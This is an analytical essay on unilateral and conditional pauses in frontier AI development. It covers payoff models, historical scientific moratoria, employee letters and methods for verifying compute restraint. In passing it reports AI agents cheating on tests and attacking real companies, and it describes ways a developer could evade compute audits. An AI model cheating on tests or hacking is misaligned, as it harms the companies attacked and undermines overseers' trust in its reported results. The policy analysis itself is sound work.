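In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) relies on a version of the golden rule that he learned partly from Scott Alexander's essays: treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander once distinguished between methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, and those that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin puts racing in the second group, because any company or country can decide that it is the good side and must be first, and they would all race if they all decided this.

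This is a fair description of how both games above end at 1, 1. It shows that "race if you think you are the more careful one" is a bad rule for everyone to follow, but it doesn't show that a developer should stop unconditionally when others won't. "Stop if the others verifiably stop" would also lead to a general pause if everyone followed it. The practical problem with that rule is that if every company waits for the others, none of them stops first.

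### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The company would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others did not pause in response, it would resume training.

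Suppose the payoffs in the first game are what a company gets each month, the race lasts 27 months, and company A stops. Company B's total then depends on whether A stops for good or only for a three-month trial.

| What B does | A stops for good | A resumes after three months unless B joins |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | 108 | 36 |
| Joins after three months | 84 | 84 |
| Joins at once | 81 | 81 |

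If A stops for good, B does best by racing alone for all 27 months. If A will resume after three months unless B joins, a B that keeps racing gets 4 a month for those three months and then 1 a month for the other 24. B therefore does better to join, though it has a reason to wait until the deadline. In the second game, even a permanent stop could lead B to pause, because B prefers to pause once it is sure that A has. A trial is therefore useful to a company that doesn't know which game its rival is playing.

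A loses three points in the trial, because it gets 0 a month instead of the 1 it would get by racing. If B then joins, A gains two points a month for 24 months, or 48 points. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that B joins is more than about 6%. In the one-off version of the second game, pausing was worthwhile only if that chance was more than 50%.

A might lose more by pausing than these figures indicate. If it also lost customers and staff, halving its payoff from racing for the remaining 24 months, it would lose 15 points from a failed trial and would need a 25% chance that B would join. And if a three-month lead were enough to win the race outright, B could refuse to join without suffering for it later. The trial works best early, while no one is close to a decisive advantage.

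Anthropic's offer of a conditional pause avoids even the three-point loss, since the company keeps building in the meantime. Alexander presents such bargains as the obvious thing to try first. Irving argues that they aren't simply easier than a unilateral pause, because a company honouring a conditional promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will respond to its own decision, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, then work with others later to make their definitions match.

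The pauses of 2026 support this. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning in August, and Anthropic delayed pretraining in November. If each had promised to do whatever the other did, they could have argued for weeks about whether either pause triggered the promise. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to. Under Irving's plan, a company stops first, and before resuming it has to decide whether anyone has followed. That decision is still ambiguous, but the ambiguity no longer keeps the company from stopping.

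Like the limited pause, Anthropic's delay has a date and moves people to alignment, but Amodei set no condition about rivals, and most research continued. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model's estimate is slightly too low. A pause that also stopped capability research would be a greater sacrifice, and would therefore give rivals something more convincing to respond to.

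Lifland wants the United States to do something similar. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Alexander's third complaint about SURA, that it would have a country stop whatever its rivals do, does not apply to this plan.

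### Wars, elections and doomsday devices

In his reply to Buterin, Alexander compared supporting the more careful AI company to four other choices. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and would not want their candidates to drop out of a race and hand it to the Republicans. He hates war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not want one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the discussion.

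Pace (2026) objects in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* that the side Alexander favours is itself building the dangerous technology. In one of Pace's analogies, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a second group arms to do it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. The question is whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too. In another analogy, a country races to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction before a worse country can.

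These cases show a weakness in Alexander's comparisons. A careful AI company's victory might put everyone at risk of dying, while a Democratic election win or a Ukrainian victory in the war would not. His nuclear example is closer, but it involves keeping an existing deterrent, and the AI race is more like building a new weapon that its makers may be unable to control.

Pace's own analogies have a different weakness. In the militia example, the Mexican government has just defeated one militia and can arrest the other. Nobody has that power over AI developers in every country, so the example is better guidance for a strong government than for a company that expects its rivals to continue even if it stops. If there were no government and the cartels were about to take over, some people who now condemn the second militia might join it.

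The two sets of analogies also assume different risks. Alexander's seem reasonable if the careful company's AI is much less dangerous than its rival's, and Pace's if both AIs are likely to lead to disaster. The analogies clarify what people disagree about, but they can't show which estimate of the risk is right.

### What an employee should do

In Pace's last example, a company that worked on AI safety has begun to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly better at safety. Should an employee stay, or resign and condemn the company as they would its competitor?

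SURA treats companies and employees alike, and Buterin's description is almost entirely about employees, who he says should resign and explain their concerns to the media and governments. But the main argument against a company stopping alone hardly applies to one person. Anthropic may lose its lead within months if it stops, but one engineer leaving is unlikely to change that lead noticeably. An engineer could therefore agree with Alexander that the company should continue and still refuse to do the work. One engineer's small effect on the lead also weakens the case that resigning will do much good, unless the resignation attracts attention or others follow.

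Alexander is right to reject a rule that employees should resign whatever their job, because the effect of leaving depends on the work they do. An engineer who makes training more efficient speeds up the race a little by staying. Someone who tests whether models deceive people may make the company's models safer, so leaving could increase the danger. The effect may be worse if many people leave at once. If the hundred most worried people left a research staff of a thousand, the company might be slower at first, but fewer people would remain to object when managers wanted to skip a test.

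The events of September provide some evidence about raising awareness. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, repeated the warning while still working there. Within about a week, the heads of four companies had called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks people who resign and warn of the danger obviously have an effect. They probably do, but it is hard to say how much Coxon's warning added. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's report on attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research had also alarmed people.

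Hubinger's example shows that employees don't always have to leave to be heard. Joe Carlsmith, who also works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that developing AI safely requires "capability restraint", the ability to restrain its development when necessary, along with progress on safety and good estimates of risk. Someone who stays can describe what happens inside the company with more authority than a person who left a year ago. They are also paid to help build what they are warning about, which may make the warning less convincing, or more convincing if they risk their job by giving it.

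### How long could the leaders wait?

How long a company can pause before its rivals overtake it depends on how far behind they are. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a longer lag in computer security in October.

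If all the leading closed developers stopped completely and the followers kept their present pace, the followers would catch up in about three months overall and six or seven months in cybersecurity. A leading developer that stopped alone would also have to worry about the other leaders, who are much closer to it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then using its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

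The followers might catch up faster than this. A company that paused could lose researchers, and customers who wanted better models, to companies that were still training. If the leaders bought fewer chips, rivals could buy more. If the leaders kept selling their models, the followers could keep using them for research, so part of the self-improvement that the pause was meant to stop would continue elsewhere.

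Catching up could also take longer than the measured lag, which comes from a period when the leaders were still advancing and the followers could learn from them, for instance by training their own models on a leading model's answers (distillation). If the leaders released nothing new, the followers would have less to copy as they got closer and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. If that halved their pace, a three-month gap would take six months to close. If extra staff and chips instead raised their pace by half, it would take two months. The leaders might also have better unreleased models, in which case their real lead would be longer than public tests suggest.

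Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping. A leader that continues at half the followers' pace loses half a month of its lead each month, so a three-month lead lasts six months. At 90% of their pace, it lasts two and a half years. A company that won't risk being overtaken could therefore still slow down somewhat on its own, though a 10% slowdown would delay its progress by only about three months over those two and a half years.

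All of this is far less time than people say they need. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. A three-month pause could be long enough to find out whether other developers will pause too, but most of the safety research would have to happen after they did.

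## Do moral appeals change what determined developers do?

Most people who want AI developers to stop have no power over them and can only appeal to their consciences. Such an appeal can persuade nearly every developer and still fail, because a single developer that continues may do the damage by itself.

### When four out of five agree

If each of n developers ignores a moral appeal with probability p, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

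| Chance that each developer goes ahead | Two developers | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

If five developers each independently have a 20% chance of ignoring a moral appeal, four of them heed it on average, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about two in three. To bring that chance below 10%, each developer's chance of ignoring the appeal would have to fall to about 2%. Developers also have to keep refusing, and if each of the five has a 2% chance each year of giving in, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 64%.

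Voluntary restraint is even harder to achieve when some developers are more determined than others. If four developers each have a 1% chance of going ahead and a fifth has a 90% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 90%. Convincing the four completely would barely change that, while lowering the fifth's chance to 80% would reduce it to about 81%. But an open letter is most likely to persuade people who already had doubts.

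The formula also assumes that developers decide independently. If all five rely on the same evidence and always reach the same decision, the chance that somebody goes ahead at p = 20% is just 20%. A frightening accident may link their decisions in this way by making every company more cautious at once. Competition has the opposite effect on caution, because a developer that expects a rival to go ahead has more reason to do so itself. Doubts about whether one company will hold back can then raise p for all of them.

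Finally, under the formula, a single defector means complete failure. That is right for a secret, which one person can publish for everybody, but less clearly right for AI, because a developer with fewer competitors might take more care, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do.

### The unilateralist's curse

The same problem arises even when nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who care only about the common good. Each could carry out some initiative alone, such as cooling the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Each estimates the initiative's value, V, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, but the estimates contain random errors. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, an agent goes ahead with a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V),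 and at least one of n agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)ⁿ.

Suppose the true value of going ahead is −1, and each agent goes ahead if its own estimate of that value is positive. If the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would go ahead 16% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 58% of the time. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, so the errors do not average out. Telling these agents to follow their consciences would not change the result, because each already goes ahead only when it believes that doing so is good.

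Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, decide by majority vote, or demand a larger margin of benefit. In one version of the model, an agent with one peer should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and an agent with three peers only if it exceeds 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to agents who allow for their own fallibility. By this reasoning, a company that feels sure it can build superintelligence safely should become less sure when equally well-informed people disagree.

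A vote among AI companies would not solve the problem, though. The companies hire from the same universities and from each other, so they may all be too optimistic for the same reasons. The voters would also be biased because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who thought an initiative was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it.

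Acting alone is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends it in general, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. An AI researcher who defies colleagues to warn the public is also acting alone.

### Szilard asks for silence

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to cause others, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard feared that Germany would build it first. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and interviews, reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in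 Paris that he might later cable a request to withhold results.

No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons. By then Szilard and his allies had persuaded Fermi to delay the Columbia papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to respect the majority. On March 31 the French were asked by telegram to delay publishing their next results too. Under the plan, journals would record when each paper arrived, so nobody would lose credit. Leading British physicists supported it. Joliot replied that it was "very reasonable but comes too late", and two days later he said that he meant to publish.

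Joliot had several reasons for refusing. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was far off, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by only two refugees. He had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published his team's result. The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives only a simpler version of this last reason. In his correspondence with Szilard, he added later in April that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would have to include every laboratory capable of the work.

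His team's next paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which decided what they could print. Physicists also withheld a measurement by Fermi and a colleague showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave it up, and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war. Scientists were more willing to keep results secret by then because German troops were overrunning France, and Breit didn't need to convince every physicist. Fermi still found secrecy absurd but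 complied because a senior colleague asked him to.

### A moratorium that held

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching Mertz on a summer course, told Berg that the experiment could spread cancer genes and had to stop. His appeal persuaded both Berg and Mertz to give it up, but two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned frog genes in *E. coli* with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Yi (2025) notes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Cohen and Boyer eventually secured the patents on gene cloning, while Mertz's contribution went unrecognised.

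In July 1974, Berg and other prominent biologists publicly asked colleagues worldwide to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other inserted genes from animal viruses. Many of the people they needed to persuade knew one another. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how researchers heard about the request at meetings in Belgium and New York before it appeared in print. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everybody complied.

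The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided to resume the work under safety rules. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that James Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the final document. Their opposition mattered little, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made its version of the rules a condition of funding.

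Compliance weakened as commercial interest grew. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid (a ring of DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, they kept working with the clones for about a month before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the rules by making an artificial gene. But money may not fully explain the weaker compliance, since many scientists had also come to think the danger was small.

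Berg (2004) reports in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments have caused no documented harm to public health. The recombinant DNA moratorium therefore shows that scientists can hold back, but not that doing so prevented a disaster. Berg doubted that the method would work as well on later controversies, partly because economic self-interest plays a larger role in them.

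### Bird flu and gene-edited babies

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help somebody make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to about a year, and nobody is known to have broken it.

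The pause did little to hold back its two leaders. Both had finished their main experiments and published their full results during the pause, after the board dropped its objection. The researchers also decided for themselves when to start again. A longer pause began in October 2014, when the American government suspended funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension three years later.

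Scientists tried something similar in 2015 with human embryo editing. *Trust in Science* compares their approach to Asilomar because in both cases a published appeal came before a large conference. The 2015 organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited.

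He had tried to make the girls resistant to HIV and said he was proud of his work. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had told him not to go ahead, but none warned the public. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised the money himself and that an ethics approval was forged. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

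The appeal may have influenced almost everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 laboratories could have done the work and each had only a 0.5% chance of trying. There would still have been a 92% chance that at least one tried. Even a strong scientific norm can fail when many people have the means to break it.

### Who held the money

| Case | Who could go ahead | Profit | Rivalry | Funders and journals | Result |
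|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two leading teams | Hopes of nuclear power | Scientific priority, and a coming war | No common funder; journals willing to help | One team refused |
| Fission in the United States, 1940 | Several universities | Little | Mainly with Germany | Journals sent papers to a committee | Near-total secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Patents, then companies | Scientific priority | NIH paid for most of the work | Held for seven months |
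| H5N1 flu, 2012 | A few dozen specialists | Little | Main results already complete | Government funders and two journals involved | Held for about a year |
| Edited embryos, 2018 | Probably hundreds of laboratories | Fame, perhaps a business | To be first | He avoided oversight | One scientist went ahead |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | About five companies | Valuations above a trillion dollars | Rivals months apart | None with power over all | No general pause |

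Having few actors helps but does not guarantee success. Szilard failed even though he needed only one more team to agree, while the 1974 moratorium held across many laboratories. Funders or journal editors could enforce restraint in most of the successful cases, and the sacrifice was brief or small. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, but frontier AI meets few of them. AI companies raise money from different investors and don't need a journal's approval to use what they discover.

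When Grace compared AI with Asilomar in 2015, AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. By 2026, the chief scientists of several leading companies were asking for ways to slow down, which gives restraint in AI one advantage it lacked then.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that would begin immediately and include every key developer. If the developers did not arrange one quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The first signers included Bengio, Russell and Musk, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

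No pause followed the letter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) says "was not heeded". In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter and did not present this as a response to it, so OpenAI may only have been between training runs.

Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, thirteen days before the date of the letter, and he announced it that July. This looks hypocritical, though a person can sincerely want everyone to stop and still decide to compete if they don't. Either way, it shows that a signature may be a poor guide to what the signer will do. The letter's proposed six-month ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would also have held back OpenAI while giving a new company time to catch up.

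Two months later, according to TIME, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike the pause letter, it contained no request for them to stop doing anything.

### Hunger strikes and resignations

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike of about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing towards superintelligence. Two others fasted for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London to press Hassabis to say that his company would halt if all the other major developers did. Neither company changed course in response. A year later Google endorsed a slower pace, but by then its rivals had already done so and AI agents had attacked real companies.

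Resignations have won at least one narrow concession. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this put most of his family's wealth at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Current and former staff of AI companies then published an open letter asking all the companies to give up such agreements and support "a culture of open criticism", as quoted in The Hill. OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed and could easily grant what Kokotajlo wanted, whereas a request to stop training would be hard to grant and would not have the same embarrassment behind it.

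When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 7, 2026, he appealed directly to other researchers' consciences. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he asked them whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. According to Marks, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

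Five days later Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had come out in favour of voluntary slowing and binding rules the day before Coxon resigned, and the summer's incidents had already alarmed the industry. Coxon therefore probably affected the timing and publicity of the industry's shift towards a slowdown more than its direction. After he resigned, OpenAI kept training a model that it had begun on August 28 and described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

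### The employees' letter

Employees of AI companies made a more cautious appeal in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026. A copy of the signer list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

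The signers asked the American government for help building the tools for a slowdown, but asked nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Signing let people like him express that worry while they kept looking for improvements.

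Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look foolish if their joint statement opened with the bridge's benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz defends the wording as close to the strongest that so many prominent people would have signed. Both may be right, since a letter that demands less usually attracts more signatures.

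OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and both paused some training that summer. Nolan attributes this partly to growing concern among employees. The Hugging Face attack is a better explanation, because OpenAI had disclosed it a week before the letter and the pauses covered the kinds of training and testing that had gone wrong. The attack probably also encouraged people to sign. The White House Accord in September did not provide the tools the signers had asked for.

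### Calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement singling out Anthropic as "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

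Twelve days after the statement appeared, Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining and its 14-day waiting period. The timing fits the idea that public criticism worked, especially as the company had just sold shares to the public and had a reputation to protect. But Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September, and no public evidence shows when he decided on the delay. If Anthropic's internal plans from early November already included the delay, the statement did not cause it.

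Accusing a company of hypocrisy is also a risky way to obtain restraint. The company can resolve the inconsistency by slowing down or by no longer warning people. The signers who want faster progress might be satisfied if the warnings stopped, which would leave the public less informed about the danger.

### Working through other people

Supporters of moral appeals can reply that the real audience is employees, voters or legislators, rather than the chief executive. An appeal might persuade these groups to put pressure on the company. Breit's use of the journals in 1940 and the NIH's adoption of the Asilomar rules show how a few scientists' concerns can become rules that others have to follow.

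Staff pressure has worked in the technology industry before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military demands for looser limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. At the time, both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

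Employees don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many had a financial stake in the company's success. Staff pressure pushes a company toward what most of its employees want, and the people most worried about AI may already have left or never joined.

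Moral appeals also have mixed effects on recruitment. If they discourage talented people from joining a company, its research should slow down. But warnings about AI have drawn other people into the industry to make AI safer. Anthropic's staff were the most likely to sign the July letter, and they build some of the world's most capable models. Concern about AI's dangers hasn't prevented the company from hiring good researchers, and may have helped it do so.

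Recent evidence is better for moral appeals that work through law. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers described AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies, and called this "a warning shot to us all". Lifland's group, which has warned about self-improving AI for years, advised a sponsor of California's SB 27. Researchers' arguments can therefore reach the legislators behind a bill, although the incidents may have mattered more in getting their attention. Warnings may still determine how people interpret an incident. Without them, legislators might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure.

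### When building seems like the right thing to do

Developers often believe that continuing is the right thing to do, which weakens appeals to their conscience. Joliot and Fermi defended publication as part of scientific morality, and He Jiankui thought he was helping families affected by HIV. A moratorium would seem immoral to anyone who agrees with the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that deaths AI could have prevented, had people not slowed it down, were "a form of murder".

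Other developers agree that AI is dangerous and build it for that reason. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if somebody other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted a greater focus on safety left to found Anthropic. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic know how dangerous AI could be but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would be as responsible. Telling them again how dangerous AI is may only convince them that their work is more important.

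These developers' reasons depend on factual claims, which critics can challenge. A developer who thinks a delay would kill patients has to explain why medicine could not use existing models in the meantime. Several companies have each claimed to be the safest builder, and most of them must be wrong, so any developer making that claim should consider the unilateralist's curse.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had thought about the morality of the atomic bomb from the beginning, but he changed his mind about working on it when his view of what other people were doing and would do changed. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on one and helped to start the British project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated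 the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

Some developers may be building self-improving AI mainly because they expect a less careful rival to build it first. Another warning may not persuade their staff to stop, but good evidence that the rival had stopped would remove their main reason for continuing.

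## How could anyone check that developers are holding back?

A developer can prove some kinds of restraint much more easily than others. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but using a finished model for research looks much like using it for anything else. If people gradually stop taking part in the research, there may be no single day when anything visibly changes.

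| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a set amount of computing | That no run exceeded the limit, at any site | Chips, power use, computing records | Chip makers, data-centre operators and cloud companies, as well as the developer |
| No use of a new model in capability research for a fixed time | When training ended, and what the model did until the wait was over | Saved versions of the model, internal logs | The developer |
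| No full recursive self-improvement | That people still take a real part in the research | Logs, approvals, what staff know and can explain | The developer and its employees |

In each case the inspector has to show that something did not happen. An inspector can prove a violation from a single log entry, but can't prove compliance from a log unless it is complete.

### Counting chips

A chip registry would list the serial number, owner and location of every advanced AI chip. Manufacturers would report each sale, owners would report each transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to compare the chips with the list. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If a site has secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere, a random sample of 100 of the site's serial numbers has a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip.

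The number of chips at a site limits how much training it can do in a given time. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a long training run. At that lower rate, about 8,000 H100s would need a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 800 would need ten years.

Counting chips is useful against a secret project, which has to get its chips from somewhere. It is much less useful against a leading developer, which openly owns far more than 8,000 chips because it has customers to serve. The count doesn't show whether the developer used those chips last month to answer questions or to train a model. Manufacturers and cloud companies have sales and billing records today, but no authority keeps a worldwide registry, and a new one would miss some of the chips already sold.

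### Recording what the chips did

To check a large company, inspectors need to know how it used its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system for this:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which code, data or model it used.
2. The company converts the time on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job. Any job that makes models more capable counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
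3. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the share of computing that went to each purpose. It also describes about 30 projects, chosen at random from those it classified as not being capability work.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

In one example, a company that uses 66% of its computing for capability research would cut this to 20% and shift much of the difference to serving customers.

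The random sample would catch large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing were capability work, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, which takes expertise.

Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat the basic system by renting chips that never appear in its log or by exploiting unclear cases in the definition of capability work. They think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a company that reported using 20% for capability work might be using 26%. An auditor could confirm a drop from 66% to 20% but could not enforce a cap to within one or two percentage points.

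Checking a limit on the size of training runs also requires records that link each run to any earlier run it continues. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and then start what it calls a new run of the same size from the resulting parameters. Each run would be below a limit of 10²⁶, but the final model would have been trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

Companies already track much of this for their own budgeting, but no public authority requires the full system. Dean and Larsen estimated the error rate rather than measuring it in a trial.

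### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would depend less on a company's records if its chips kept their own. A chip could help prove where it is by answering a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km from the sender. The reply time can show that a chip is still roughly where its owner says, but not what it is computing.

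Researchers have proposed chips that occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in their memory. The developer would later hand over its training record, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same fingerprints. If the developer had left out part of its training, some fingerprints would match nothing in the record. A stricter design would make chips stop working in large groups unless they had a current licence.

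Some data-centre chips can already produce a signed report of the software they are running. Using chips to enforce a limit on training is still at the research stage. The owner has physical possession of the chip and may be a government with the skill to tamper with it. Chips already in use would also need new software or have to be replaced before this could work widely.

### Following a new model through the logs

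Dean and Larsen's log could also help to check a waiting period, because it records which model did each piece of work and which research jobs the model launched. The check might go as follows:

1. When training ends, an evaluator records the date and a fingerprint of the model.
2. During the wait, the evaluator searches the log for every internal job that used the model.
3. The evaluator follows the links from those jobs to any experiments or training runs they started.
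4. The evaluator reads a sample of the transcripts to see what the work was for.

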